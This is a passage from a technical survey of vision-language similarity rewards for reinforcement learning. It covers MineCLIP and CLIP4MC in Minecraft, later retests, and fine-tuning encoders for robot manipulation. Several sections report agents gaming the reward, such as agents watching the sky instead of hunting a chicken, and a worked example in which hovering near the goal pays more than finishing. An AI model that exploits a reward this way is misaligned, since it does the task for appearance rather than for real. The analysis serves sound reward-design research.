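The policy takes as input the current frame, a compass reading, the agent's position and the 27 blocks around it, and chooses among 89 actions. Fan and colleagues train it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO learns only from fresh runs, and processing every new frame with a 150-million-parameter model takes a lot of compute, so they reduced the compute needed in several ways.

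The text encoder runs once per task. Consecutive windows share 15 of their 16 frames, so the program keeps the old frame embeddings, encodes only the newest frame and repeats the combining step, which takes little compute. This works because MineCLIP encodes frames separately. S3D, the main encoder in RoboCLIP, processes a clip as a whole and would have to reprocess the whole window at every step. The policy also uses MineCLIP's frame embedding as its visual input, so the same encoding is used for both the reward and the policy.

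Fan and colleagues also added self-imitation, which trains the policy every 100,000 steps to copy saved runs. The program saves a run if it succeeds or if its total reward is well above the average of those already saved. This made learning much faster and more stable. For tasks without a success signal, however, the saved runs are those that MineCLIP scored highly, so the agent also copies any false positives among them.

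PPO's exploration also made MineCLIP's scores much less reliable. PPO chooses partly random actions, which makes the camera jump about in a way rarely seen in footage of human players. Fan and colleagues therefore added a penalty for abrupt changes in the policy's choices from one step to the next.

### Two reward formulas

For tasks involving animals and monsters, the reward is the chance-corrected formula from earlier, $\max(P - 1/N, 0)$, which Fan and colleagues call Direct. The negative prompts come from related tasks, so those for "shear a sheep" may include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep".

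Direct worked poorly for things that stand still. An agent looking for a nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game, could stare at the portal from a distance and collect reward at every step without going near it. For such tasks, the researchers used a formula called Delta:

$$r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$$

If the portal comes into view and $P$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the agent gets a reward of 0.8 once. It gets nothing for continuing to look at the portal, and −0.8 if it looks away and $P$ falls back to 0.1. Before discounting, the rewards over a run add up to the final $P$ minus the initial $P$.

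Delta failed on the animal tasks. Agents successfully hunted a cow in 83.5% of test runs with Direct and in none with Delta. They also never succeeded when the reward was the probability $P$ alone, without subtracting the chance level $1/N$ or clipping at zero. Neither step seems sufficient to explain such a surprisingly large effect, because an agent that stares at a cow earns almost as much either way. Subtracting $1/N$ stops the agent from earning reward just by staying in the run, and clipping removes some noise when no cow is in view.

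### Results on twelve tasks

Fan and colleagues trained one agent for each group of four tasks. In the animal group, cows, sheep and pigs all appear near the agent, and acting on the wrong animal counts as failure. In the combat group, the agent starts with diamond armour and a sword. On these eight tasks, agents with a MineCLIP reward also received the ordinary success reward. The hand-written reward uses the simulator's exact state to reward the agent for approaching an animal or landing a hit. The last four tasks are "creative" and had no success test in code.

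The table gives the percentage of successful test runs, averaged over three seeds, and the spread between seeds.

| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Hand-written reward | Success reward only | Plain CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
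| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Combat a spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 ± 33.8 | 0.0 |
| Combat a zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 ± 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Combat a pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Combat an enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Find a nether portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 89.8 ± 5.7 | – | – | 26.3 ± 32.6 |
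| Find an ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 54.3 ± 40.7 | – | – | 9.9 ± 14.1 |
| Dig a hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 88.1 ± 13.3 | – | – | 0.0 |
| Lay a carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | – | – | 0.0 |

MineCLIP clearly helped agents learn to milk and hunt a cow. They learned almost nothing from the success reward alone, but adding the attention version of MineCLIP raised their success rates to 64.5% and 83.5%. On the sheep tasks, however, the hand-written reward did far better than MineCLIP. No agent defeated the enderman, a monster from late in the game, even with the hand-written reward, so we can learn little about MineCLIP from its 0% on that task.

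Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP comparable to the hand-written reward because a paired t-test over the eight tasks found no significant difference (p = 0.40), but that test can't establish that the two are equal. The hand-written reward averages 45% and the attention version of MineCLIP averages 37%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the same figures, runs from 27 points in favour of the hand-written reward to 12 points in favour of MineCLIP.

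The spread between seeds is often huge. For milking a cow, two seeds at 91% and one at 12% would produce the reported 64.5 ± 37.1. For finding an ocean, the reported 33.4 ± 45.6 fits one seed at about 98% and two at about 1%, in which case no agent's success rate would be close to the average. The hand-written reward was just as erratic on the animal tasks, so the similarity reward is not the only source of the instability. The erratic baseline also weakens MineCLIP's best result, a 35-point lead in hunting cows, because the baseline's spread on that task is 36 points.

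The results for sheep may reflect the training procedure as much as the reward. Fan and colleagues also trained a single agent to imitate successful runs from all twelve tasks. It sheared sheep in 73.5% of test runs, up from 12.1%, and found the portal in 99.1%, though its success at hunting cows fell to 46.8%. Training with MineCLIP had therefore produced enough good shearing runs to learn from, but the original agents had not learned to shear reliably from them.

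This combined agent also learned new tasks faster. It succeeded in 1.3% of runs when told to hunt a pig, a task it had never practised. After brief further training with the MineCLIP reward, it reached 46.0%. An agent trained from scratch with the same reward, for as many steps as this further training, stayed at 0%.

### Why plain CLIP did worse than no guidance

On the eight animal and combat tasks, agents with plain CLIP as the similarity reward never succeeded. Agents trained to fight a spider with the success reward alone had succeeded 47.8% of the time, so CLIP's score hurt performance on that task. Fan and colleagues suspect that the score is misleading because Minecraft's blocky animals look too different from real ones.

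Another of their experiments suggests that the problem lies in matching images to words. To test how well policies cope with new terrain, weather and lighting, they trained agents that used plain CLIP's image encoder but learned by imitation. In familiar surroundings, these agents milked a cow in 90.0% of runs and hunted one in 72.7%. The policy also had other inputs, but CLIP's image embeddings evidently contained enough detail to act on. In the simulated kitchen, CLIP had likewise detected an open microwave in images but failed to match it to the right words.

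Fine-tuning still improved the image encoder. In the new conditions, success at hunting a cow fell to 16.7% for agents with plain CLIP's encoder and to 55.9% for agents with MineCLIP's.

### Creative tasks scored by the reward model itself

Fan and colleagues used the attention version of MineCLIP to measure the high success rates for digging holes and laying carpets, because they had no way to check success in code. The same model had supplied the reward for one set of agents, so an agent that had learned to score well without doing the task would still have been counted as successful.

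To test how well MineCLIP's reward separates successful runs from failed ones, the researchers asked people to collect 100 of each for each of the four tasks. They averaged the reward over each run, used a clustering algorithm to split the averages into two groups, and counted the higher group as successes. They compared these labels with the human ones using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The attention version of MineCLIP scored between 97.4% and 100%. Plain CLIP scored 98.4% for finding an ocean, but only 48.7% for finding a portal. Labeling every run a success would score 67%, because half the runs were successes.

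This is good evidence that MineCLIP can separate clear successes from clear failures. It is weaker evidence about the trained agents, because people chose the test runs in advance, while the agents' runs come from a search for high scores. Checking the agents' own highest-scoring runs would have addressed this concern more directly. MineCLIP was also less accurate on more complicated tasks. In Fan and colleagues' tests on YouTube clips, the attention version's F1 score was 95.9% for riding a minecart, but 78.7% for building a farm and 63.7% for building a house.

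### CLIP4MC: cleaner clips and larger cows

An agent hunting a cow needs a reward that rises as it gets closer. Jiang and colleagues found that MineCLIP gives similarly high scores whenever the right animal is in view, near or far. They also found many training pairs whose speech did not match the video, for example because the player was talking about something off screen. They designed their encoder, CLIP4MC, to fix both problems.

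They first made new transcripts from the audio, because YouTube's automatic ones contained errors, overlapping passages and no punctuation. After searching for Minecraft terms, they took 16 seconds of video around each matching passage, divided it into three segments at points where the content changed, and kept the segment that matched the text best. They then selected 640,000 of 1.28 million pairs, to give a dataset the same size as MineCLIP's. They preferred clips in which the creature or object in the text appeared large on screen, and filled any remaining places with the pairs that MineCLIP scored highest.

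An adapted version of MineCLIP produces an embedding for each small patch of a frame, which makes it possible to measure the size of a cow in the frame without human labels. The program marks the patches that match "cow" better than any other name on a list, then draws a box around the largest connected group.

The size of this box then changes the training. At first, Jiang and colleagues gave less weight to pairs with a small target, but the encoder still learned to separate matching from non-matching pairs just as firmly. They therefore made some of the labels wrong on purpose. With a probability that depends on the target's size, the program replaces the correct clip for a passage with an unrelated one:

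$$P_{\text{swap}} = P_{\max}\cdot\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{A}{\tau A_{\text{frame}}}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the area of the box, $A_{\text{frame}}$ is the area of the frame, $P_{\max}$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.02. If the cow fills 1% of the frame, the program swaps the clip a quarter of the time. If the cow fills 2% or more (2% is a square about 29 pixels wide in these videos), it never swaps the clip. A passage about a cow is therefore paired less consistently with a distant cow than with a near one, so the encoder learns to score the distant cow lower.

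The method assumes that a larger target means the agent is closer to finishing, which is sensible for hunting. It doesn't help with digging a hole, since there is no hole to measure until the agent has dug one. The limit of 0.5 on swapping is meant to preserve what MineCLIP has learned about such tasks.

### Easy tasks and hard chases

Jiang and colleagues compared three encoders: CLIP4MC, the original MineCLIP, and a MineCLIP retrained on their cleaned dataset without swapping. The agents trained with PPO for a million steps, without self-imitation. They also received a success reward. The table shows the percentage of successful runs over four seeds, with standard errors.

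| Task | CLIP4MC | MineCLIP, cleaned data | MineCLIP, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.5 ± 2.0 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.5 |
| Shear a sheep | 74.6 ± 2.1 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 73.2 ± 1.8 |
| Combat a spider | 85.8 ± 0.9 | 75.4 ± 10.1 | 82.7 ± 2.5 |
| Combat a zombie | 70.4 ± 8.3 | 63.6 ± 8.7 | 57.4 ± 3.7 |
| Hunt a cow | 39.8 ± 2.5 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 11.6 ± 11.1 |
| Hunt a sheep | 45.9 ± 7.2 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 28.5 ± 16.7 |
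| Hunt a pig | 30.6 ± 8.4 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 26.1 ± 3.5 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The encoders barely differed on milking and shearing. CLIP4MC was consistently best on the hunting tasks, where the agent has to chase the animal after the first hit. It also seems to have made training more reliable. The original MineCLIP's 11.6 ± 11.1 for hunting a cow is consistent with one seed near 45% and three near zero, while CLIP4MC's small error means that the agent learned something with all four seeds.

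The comparison gives the new encoders an advantage, because Jiang and colleagues trained each one for 20 epochs and kept the version that gave the best reinforcement learning results, whereas the original MineCLIP came as a single finished model. Choosing an encoder this way also requires a ground-truth reward.

They then checked the effect of swapping on 5,000 steps of cow hunting. The correlation between the reward and the size of the cow, on a scale that emphasises small sizes, was 0.81 for CLIP4MC, 0.66 for the retrained MineCLIP and 0.62 for the original. The 0.81 shows that the training had its intended effect, but it can't show that size is a good measure of progress, because the same size estimates were used to train the encoder. The hunting results are better evidence that size is a good measure.

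The original MineCLIP's results differ greatly from those Fan and colleagues reported for the same model. The success rate for hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to 11.6%, while the rate for shearing a sheep rose from 12.1% to 73.2%. The two teams used different prompts, actions and training budgets, and only Fan and colleagues used self-imitation. Fan and colleagues also placed the sheep among cows and pigs, and trained one agent on four tasks. Success rates in Minecraft therefore depend on the whole training setup, and rates from different papers are weak evidence of which encoder is better.

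### The agent that watched the sky

When Jiang and colleagues trained agents with the original MineCLIP to hunt a chicken, the agents tended to keep looking at the sky, which evidently earned a high similarity reward. The agents didn't learn to kill a chicken in any of the four seeds. With the cleaned data, agents succeeded in 15.3% of runs, which supports the researchers' view that mismatched clips and passages had caused the problem.

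The reward formula may also have contributed. It measures only how well a view matches the target prompt compared with other prompts, so a view of empty sky can score well for "chicken" if it matches "cow" and "spider" slightly worse.

The agent could have earned more reward by killing the chicken than by staring at the sky. At the weight that Jiang and colleagues used, staring for a whole run could earn at most about 10. The reward of 100 for killing the chicken was worth more than that, even after discounting, if the kill came within about the first 230 steps. A success reward can correct a bad similarity score only if the agent sometimes succeeds, and this agent never did because it settled for a small, reliable reward and stopped exploring.

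### Better retrieval, worse hunting

Developers often test encoders on retrieval, which means finding the text that matches a clip, or the reverse. Jiang and colleagues compared retrieval performance with usefulness as a reward by training the same MineCLIP architecture on three datasets: their full cleaned dataset, a version selected only by MineCLIP's match score, not by target size, and a random sample of the original database.

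The version selected without regard to size did best at retrieval. It ranked the right text first for 12.7% of clips and the right clip first for 14.1% of texts, compared with 12.4% and 13.1% for the full cleaned dataset. But after 500,000 steps of training to hunt a cow, agents using the encoder that was better at retrieval succeeded in 0.7% of runs, while agents using the other encoder succeeded in 15.6%.

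Retrieval scores, including SigLIP 2's better score on COCO, mostly measure whether an encoder can distinguish very different scenes, but the agent needs an encoder that can distinguish a cow ten blocks away from one five blocks away.

The evidence is modest, though. The retrieval scores differ by a point or less. By a million steps, the hunting success rates had moved to 12.1% and 17.3%, with standard errors of 12.0 and 10.6, so that difference could easily be chance. For shearing, the encoder with the better retrieval scores was slightly ahead. The random sample gave the worst retrieval scores and, after a million steps, the lowest success at hunting (4.0%). Retrieval scores may therefore be enough to identify a badly trained encoder but too coarse to rank good ones.

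### Later uses and a less favourable retest

Later work still uses MineCLIP, though often for purposes other than providing rewards. DECKARD took rewards from it, while STEVE-1, an agent that follows written instructions, uses its embeddings to represent goals. *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses its image encoder to process what the agent sees. *FOUNDER* (2025) includes a baseline that learns from recorded play using the Direct reward, with MineCLIP's embeddings as the agent's observations.

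The 2025 version of *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a benchmark of more than 3,000 Minecraft tasks. The paper again tests MineCLIP as a judge. Experienced players watched pairs of videos of the same task and said which attempt was better. On the 236 pairs with a clear preference, MineCLIP's average F1 score was 34.6%. A system based on GPT-4o, which first writes criteria for the task and then grades sampled frames against them, scored 84.0%. Both scored 73.0% on mining tasks, but MineCLIP scored only 11.0% on survival and 0% on exploration.

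These figures are consistent with the near-perfect scores from 2022, because the tests were different. Fan and colleagues asked MineCLIP to separate success from failure on four tasks, whereas here it had to compare two attempts that might both be partly successful. The second test is closer to what an agent faces in training, because the agent has to learn which of its many imperfect attempts were better.

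The newest test of the reward itself is also unfavourable. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on four Minecraft tasks with several rewards that use only images and a written goal. In their proposed method, a program draws 50 pairs of past screenshots for every 1,000 steps of play and asks Gemini 2.0 Flash, a generative vision-language model, which screenshot in each pair is closer to the goal. Two small networks learn from the answers. One scores single screenshots, and the other compares the current screenshot with the one from 16 steps earlier and returns 1 for progress, −1 for regress or 0 if the comparison is unclear. The reward is the average of the two networks' outputs. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method, learns only to score single screenshots.

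| Reward | Combat a spider | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, from the exact state | 99% | 38% | 67% | 58% |
| Success only | 84% | 37% | 47% | 15% |
| Plain CLIP | 59% | 37% | 40% | 2% |
| MineCLIP | 11% | 31% | 20% | 9% |
| RL-VLM-F | 53% | 50% | 47% | 29% |
| VLM-AR3L | 85% | 95% | 70% | 52% |

MineCLIP did worse than the success reward alone on all four tasks, and worse than plain CLIP on every task except hunting a cow. This reverses the 2022 result, in which plain CLIP never succeeded at any of these tasks.

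However, the retest used MineCLIP in an unusually weak form. Chen and colleagues used its raw score for the goal prompt as the reward, without subtracting a chance level. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, omitting that correction had reduced success at hunting a cow from 83.5% to zero. The retest's agents also had no success reward and no self-imitation, and Chen and colleagues warn that the lack of self-imitation means their results are not directly comparable with the original ones. Each result comes from three seeds with five test runs each, so a single run changes one agent's success rate by 20 points.

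They also tested the encoders separately, which avoids the problems of reinforcement learning. For each task, they prepared 100 pairs of screenshots and checked how often each model correctly classified whether the second image was closer to the goal. Chance is 50%. MineCLIP was right for 39% to 56% of the pairs, plain CLIP for 50% to 64%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 76% to 82%. Pairs of still images give MineCLIP little chance to use what it learned about movement from video. But the gap to Gemini is large, and newer models may well do better, since Gemini 2.0 Flash dates from 2024.

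MineCLIP is still faster, taking about 0.02 seconds per query on one consumer graphics card. VLM-AR3L reduces the computation needed for the larger model by sending it one pair for every 20 steps and using the small networks to compute rewards in between. Its agents also get their visual input from MineCLIP's frozen image encoder.

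## Fine-tuning an encoder for robot scenes with little data

MineCLIP was trained on 640,000 narrated clips of Minecraft, the game its agents would play. No narrated dataset of that size exists for one robot arm at one table, so a programmer fine-tuning an encoder for that scene may have only a few thousand recordings.

The programmer can keep the encoder frozen and change only the prompts and the reward formula, which takes no training data. Another option is to train a small network on top of the frozen embeddings. This takes some labelled recordings, and the network can only use distinctions that the embeddings already contain. If CLIP gives a closed gripper and an open one almost the same vector, the network will have trouble telling them apart.

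Fine-tuning the encoder itself can create new distinctions. To limit how much the encoder changes, many researchers train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. LoRA, a common method, trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a large weight matrix. For a 768-by-768 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, training adjusts 12,288 weights instead of 589,824.

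The main risk of fine-tuning is that the encoder loses its ability to handle wording outside the new data. If every training sentence is about red and yellow blocks, nothing in the loss preserves the match between the word "kettle" and pictures of kettles. Keeping CLIP's original loss in the training objective is one safeguard. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) does this while training a CLIP-based reward outside robotics, and weights the original and new losses equally. The captions come from its own dataset, though, so the original loss presumably does less to preserve matches for words missing from that dataset.

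### Training a small network on frozen embeddings

In *VITA*, Ziakas and Russo (2025) kept a ViT-B/32 encoder frozen and trained several small networks on 2,986 successful recordings of one robot arm moving objects in toy kitchens. The networks predicted progress, and the label for frame $t$ of a recording with $T$ frames was $t/T$, so nobody had to label frames by hand.

One network received only the current frame and the instruction as input. Another was recurrent and carried forward a summary of earlier frames. VITA, the proposed method, updates a small module with one training step at every frame, even during use, so the module's weights store what has happened so far.

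The table gives the rank correlation between predicted progress and the true order of frames in successful runs, where 1 is perfect. The nine shifted sets had new scenes, tasks or robots. The last column shows how many of five sets of clumsy, partly random runs correctly got a lower correlation than the expert runs.

| Method | Familiar setting | Nine shifted sets | Clumsy sets recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
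| Frozen CLIP, plain cosine | 0.04 | −0.13 to 0.11 | 2 of 5 |
| Frozen CLIP, goal-baseline regularization | 0.03 | −0.23 to 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Small network, one frame | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.21 | 4 of 5 |
| Small recurrent network | 0.77 | 0.43 to 0.86 | 4 of 5 |
| VITA | 0.78 | 0.49 to 0.82 | 5 of 5 |

Memory made far more difference than the extra layer. A half-folded shirt looks the same whether the robot is folding or unfolding it, so a score based on a single frame can't differ between the two. But a network that only counted frames would also score 1 on successful runs, so some of the gain from memory could come from counting.

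The differences shrank when the scores served as rewards. Ziakas and Russo trained policies on recorded expert runs of ten Metaworld tasks. Policies trained with VITA's reward had an average return of 0.815, compared with 0.746 to 0.785 for the other CLIP-based rewards and 0.779 for Metaworld's hand-written reward, whose confidence interval overlaps VITA's. Since all the recordings showed experts, a policy could probably do well under almost any reward by staying close to the experts' behavior. Training an agent that explores for itself would be a harder test of the rewards.

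### Teaching CLIP where things are

CLIP can recognise a red block and a yellow block without detecting which one is on top. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, found that an agent rewarded with CLIP's plain dot product learned to balance a double pendulum but failed on all three of their tasks about the positions of objects. In one series of images, the score for "yellow object close to a blue object" rose as the objects got closer, then dipped in the image where they were closest.

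The researchers used CLIP's ability to recognize named objects to train it on what it does badly. A program placed the arm and the objects at random, took random actions and saved the images. The researchers supplied the object names in advance. For each name, a technique called Grad-CAM produced a heatmap of the image regions that raised CLIP's match with that name, and the program took the hottest point as the object's position.

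Simple rules then turned the positions into captions. With $x$ pointing right and $y$ pointing up, object 1 is "on the left of" object 2 if $x_1 < x_2$, and "on top of" it if

$$|x_1-x_2|<\epsilon_1 \quad\text{and}\quad y_2<y_1<y_2+\epsilon_2$$

The other relations were "right of", "below", "in between", "in front of", "behind", "close to" and "inside of". The researchers used a second camera at the side to capture depth for "in front of" and "behind", and a camera tilted 45 degrees downwards for "close to" and "inside of". With these captions, they trained a model with CLIP's architecture and contrastive loss, starting from CLIP's weights.

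The method needs no human labels, but the encoder can only be as good as the rules used to caption its training images. The rules for "close to" and "inside of" use the same distance test with different thresholds, so a small block right beside a cup could get the caption "inside".

The program gave a reward of 1 if the goal sentence scored higher than every negative prompt, and 0 otherwise. This worked better than using the continuous score. Agents learned to push one puck close to another, stack a yellow block on a red one, and place the yellow block to the right of the red one. They did about as well as agents with a reward computed from the true positions. Each result is an average over three seeds, and the tasks were confined to a plane, which removes much of the difficulty of judging depth.

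To test unseen instructions, Mahmoudieh and colleagues first trained a separate agent on each of 18 tasks, which combined three relations with six ordered pairs of red, green and yellow blocks. They recorded 50 runs per task and trained a single policy to imitate these runs, with the instruction as an input. The 18 test tasks paired one of these colours with blue, which was absent from the policy's training instructions and images. The blocks were in the right arrangement for an average of 29.9 steps out of at most 100 on the training tasks, and 22.4 on the blue ones. A policy that received no instruction averaged 14.8 steps on the blue tasks, so the instruction added about 7.6.

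This is a real gain, but it is evidence about the policy rather than the reward. The policy received its instructions through CLIP's own text encoder, and none of the relations were new. The experiment doesn't show that the fine-tuned reward model would handle a paraphrase or a relation outside its nine rules.

### Naming the motion between two frames

A reward can also depend on what the last action changed, which a caption about object positions doesn't describe. *CLIP-Motion* (Dang, Edelkamp and Ribault, 2023) trained a model to match two consecutive observations with a sentence such as "Gripper is moving to the Cube". The model has a design based on CLIP's but uses much smaller networks, with a two-layer text encoder and a ResNet18 for images.

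For each of two simulated tasks, they collected 300,000 training steps and 90,000 validation steps from good and bad policies with added noise. Rules based on the true distances before and after each step supplied the labels. In use, the program finds the best-matching sentence and looks up its reward:

| Motion in the pick-and-place task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Not moving to the cube, or not moving the cube to the goal | −1 |
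| Moving to the cube, or moving the cube to the goal | 0 |
| Cube on the goal without the gripper | 1 |
| Gripper holding the cube on the goal | 2 |

An agent cannot profit from moving back and forth under this scheme, because approaching earns nothing and retreating costs 1.

On the easier task of moving the gripper to a point, the model labeled the motion correctly 94.6% of the time from exact positions and 93.8% from images. The agents did about as well as agents with hindsight relabeling, which treats whatever a failed run achieved as its goal. On pick-and-place, accuracy was 91.5% from positions and 82.4% from images. The agents learned faster at first than those with hindsight relabeling but ended slightly below them. The errors with images arose partly because the cube or the arm could hide the goal position from the only camera, and Dang and colleagues had to add the task's success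 reward when using images.

They then retrained the position-based model until its accuracy reached 99.1% and 96.1%. Agents learned faster and ended with higher success rates. This links offline accuracy to learned success more directly than most encoder comparisons do, because the task, the reward values and the learning algorithm stayed the same. But each setting had only three trials, and the model only had to handle sentences from a fixed list.

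*CLIP feature-based randomized control using images and text for multiple tasks* (2024) applies a similar idea to CLIP itself. The paper reports that CLIP is suitable for naming objects but not for distinguishing motions such as opening and closing. The labels for fine-tuning come from the object's distance to its target. The program saves an image only when that distance has changed by more than a threshold, so the dataset doesn't fill with frames in which nothing happens.

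### Losses that put frames in order

CLIP's loss rewards the right match between a whole recording and its caption, but an agent also needs the score to rise along the way. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, fine-tuned CLIP's encoders with an extra term for this:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\max\big(0,\ S(v^i_{1:t},c^i)-S(v^i_{1:t+1},c^i)\big)$$

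Here $S(v_{1:t},c)$ is the score of the first $t$ frames with caption $c$. The extra term is zero while the score rises, and it grows with every drop. The researchers also replaced cosine similarity with a transformer that reads the frame and caption embeddings together, because separate embeddings lost too much information about whether the task was complete.

Their Metaworld data had 40 successful recordings for each of 50 tasks, plus 1,600 failures. They made the failures by replacing 70% of an expert's actions with random ones, and used them without captions, only as negatives. They trained a second version of the model on 698,000 recordings of other robots in real laboratories. The table gives the agents' success rates at the point in training where Metaworld's hand-written reward solves each task. All agents also received the success reward.

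| Data for the reward model | 12 easier tasks | 13 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (success reward only) | 53% | 62% |
| 3,600 recordings from Metaworld | 65% | 91% |
| 698,000 recordings of other robots | 54% | 72% |

A few thousand recordings from the test scene helped much more than almost 200 times as many from other scenes. The small dataset had an advantage, though, because it included the test tasks. When Alakuijala and colleagues trained on 40 tasks and tested on six others, agents still succeeded in 72% of runs, compared with 41% using the success reward alone and about 50% using RoboCLIP's reward fine-tuned on the same data. The unseen tasks used the same robot and simulator, so this is evidence that the method can handle new instructions in a familiar scene.

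A model can also learn the order of events without text. RARM, a 2026 reward by Yang and colleagues, uses LoRA adapters on an image encoder and treats time-reversed clips as negatives, which differ from the originals only in frame order. After 30 practice runs on a real arm, a policy trained with RARM picked up an eraser in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 9 for a policy trained with a success reward. The reward formula still matters after such training. In one pair of cloth-folding recordings, removing the rule that ignores uncertain matches gave the failed run almost twice the reward of the successful one.

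### Failed attempts as hard negatives

Videos of people closing drawers seldom show a drawer left slightly open, so a model trained on them can distinguish closing from opening and still give a high score to a drawer left ajar. Training the encoder to classify robot recordings as success or failure could fix this, but with little data it may learn to give high scores only to recordings that resemble the successful ones in its training set.

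Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adapt2Reward*, instead sort each task's failures into three clusters by their embeddings. (Yanting Yang is not the Yang of RARM.) Each cluster gets a "failure prompt", a few trainable vectors placed before the task's instruction. For a successful video $v$ with instruction $y$, training raises

$$\frac{\exp(v\cdot y/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(v\cdot y_j/\tau)+\sum_{k=1}^{3}\exp(v\cdot f_k/\tau)}$$

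where $f_1$ to $f_3$ are the embeddings of the instruction with each failure prompt. The video must therefore match "close the drawer" better than three learned versions of failing to close it. Failed videos get a similar loss that pulls them towards their own cluster's prompt.

The training data had 560 robot videos per task, including failures, plus videos of people. The robot then planned its movements by predicting several possible futures and choosing the one with the highest score. On four tasks with no robot videos in the training data, it succeeded in 30% of attempts when the reward model was trained only on robot videos, and in 69% when videos of people doing six kinds of task were added. Random actions succeeded 15% of the time. *LIV* (2023), a CLIP model trained on kitchen videos with a loss based on progress, reached 39% after fine-tuning on the same successful videos.

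The human videos seem to have protected the model from overfitting to a few robot tasks. Including failures also helped, and a mixture of random behaviour and near successes worked better than either alone. In a separate simulator with 68 tasks, most policies trained by reinforcement learning with Adapt2Reward matched or beat those trained with a hand-written success reward. Extra objects on the table still hurt performance, and success at pushing a box onto a book fell by 32 points to 61%.

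Failures can also be described in text. *Learning Manipulation Skills through Robot Chain-of-Thought with Sparse Failure Guidance* (2024) compares video with detailed descriptions of the task and with human-written descriptions of likely failures. This is worth trying before any fine-tuning, since it only requires writing a few sentences.

Newer work applies the same lesson to generative models. *Robometer* (2026) uses LoRA to fine-tune its reward model on 9,440 failed and 1,282 successful recordings, which takes about eight hours on one GPU. *DenseReward* (2026) trains its model to label events such as a collision or a dropped object when the reward falls.

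### A procedure for fine-tuning

It is best to build the test before the training set. Alakuijala and colleagues found that test loss was a poor guide to progress, and so were retrieval scores, as in Minecraft. So they grouped recordings that started from the same scene, with the arm grasping a different object in each, and counted how often the correct recording scored highest. They had only 19 groups, which gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points at 75% accuracy; 200 groups would reduce it to about 3.

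The test should also include paraphrases, new objects and at least one task that was not in the training data. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021) reports that a reward trained on scripted instructions also worked with people's natural wording, and attributes this to a pretrained language model. Fine-tuning can damage this ability, so the original encoder should be evaluated on the same test for comparison.

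For several related tasks, about 40 successes and 30 failures per task is a reasonable first dataset. At 12 frames per recording, as in *Video-Language Critic*, that is roughly 840 frames per task, with one label per recording rather than per frame. If there are only a handful of tasks, Adapt2Reward's 560 recordings per task are a safer guide. If a simulator can label frames by rule, the number of recordings hardly matters, and the effort is better spent checking the rules by hand on a few hundred images.

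At least half of the failures should be near misses, such as a grasp that closes beside the mug, a drawer left slightly open or the right movement with the wrong object. Random behaviour can supply the rest. Successful clips played in reverse are useful as failures for movements with a direction, but not for holding a pose, because the reversed clip still shows a success.

The first step is to train a small recurrent network on the frozen embeddings. If it can't separate the near misses, the next step is to add adapters and mix general captioned images or videos of people into every batch, so that the encoder can still handle wording outside the training sentences. Regular checks on the test groups during training show when accuracy on new wording starts to fall. The version to keep is the last one before that fall, even if accuracy on the training sentences is still rising. The final step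 is to train an agent briefly, label its highest-scoring failures, add them to the negatives and fine-tune again, repeating until another round no longer raises the agent's true success rate on tasks kept out of the training data.

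## Adding the similarity score to a task's own sparse reward

Errors in the similarity score matter less when a program can check success without the encoder, for example by reading how far a drawer is open in a simulator or by using a switch that a real drawer presses. The task then has its own sparse reward, and the similarity score only has to guide exploration until the arm starts to succeed.

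The usual method, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, is to add the score to the task reward at every step:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + w\cos(x_t, g)$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the current frame, $g$ is the embedding of the goal prompt, and $w$ is a weight.

### When hovering pays more than finishing

Suppose the drawer task has only three states, with invented scores in CLIP's usual range. In the start state the drawer is closed and the frame scores 0.22. In the near state the drawer is almost open and the frame scores 0.29. In the goal state it is fully open, the frame scores 0.30, and the run ends with a task reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.99 and the weight is 0.05.

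An agent in the near state that finishes the task gets 1 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.015 and nothing afterwards. If it stays there, it gets only 0.0145 per step, but without a time limit these discounted rewards add up to 0.0145/(1 − 0.99) = 1.45. The best policy is therefore to leave the drawer almost open forever. A limit of 100 steps would reduce the return from staying to 0.92 and make finishing better, but with a limit of 500 steps the return from staying would still be 1.44.

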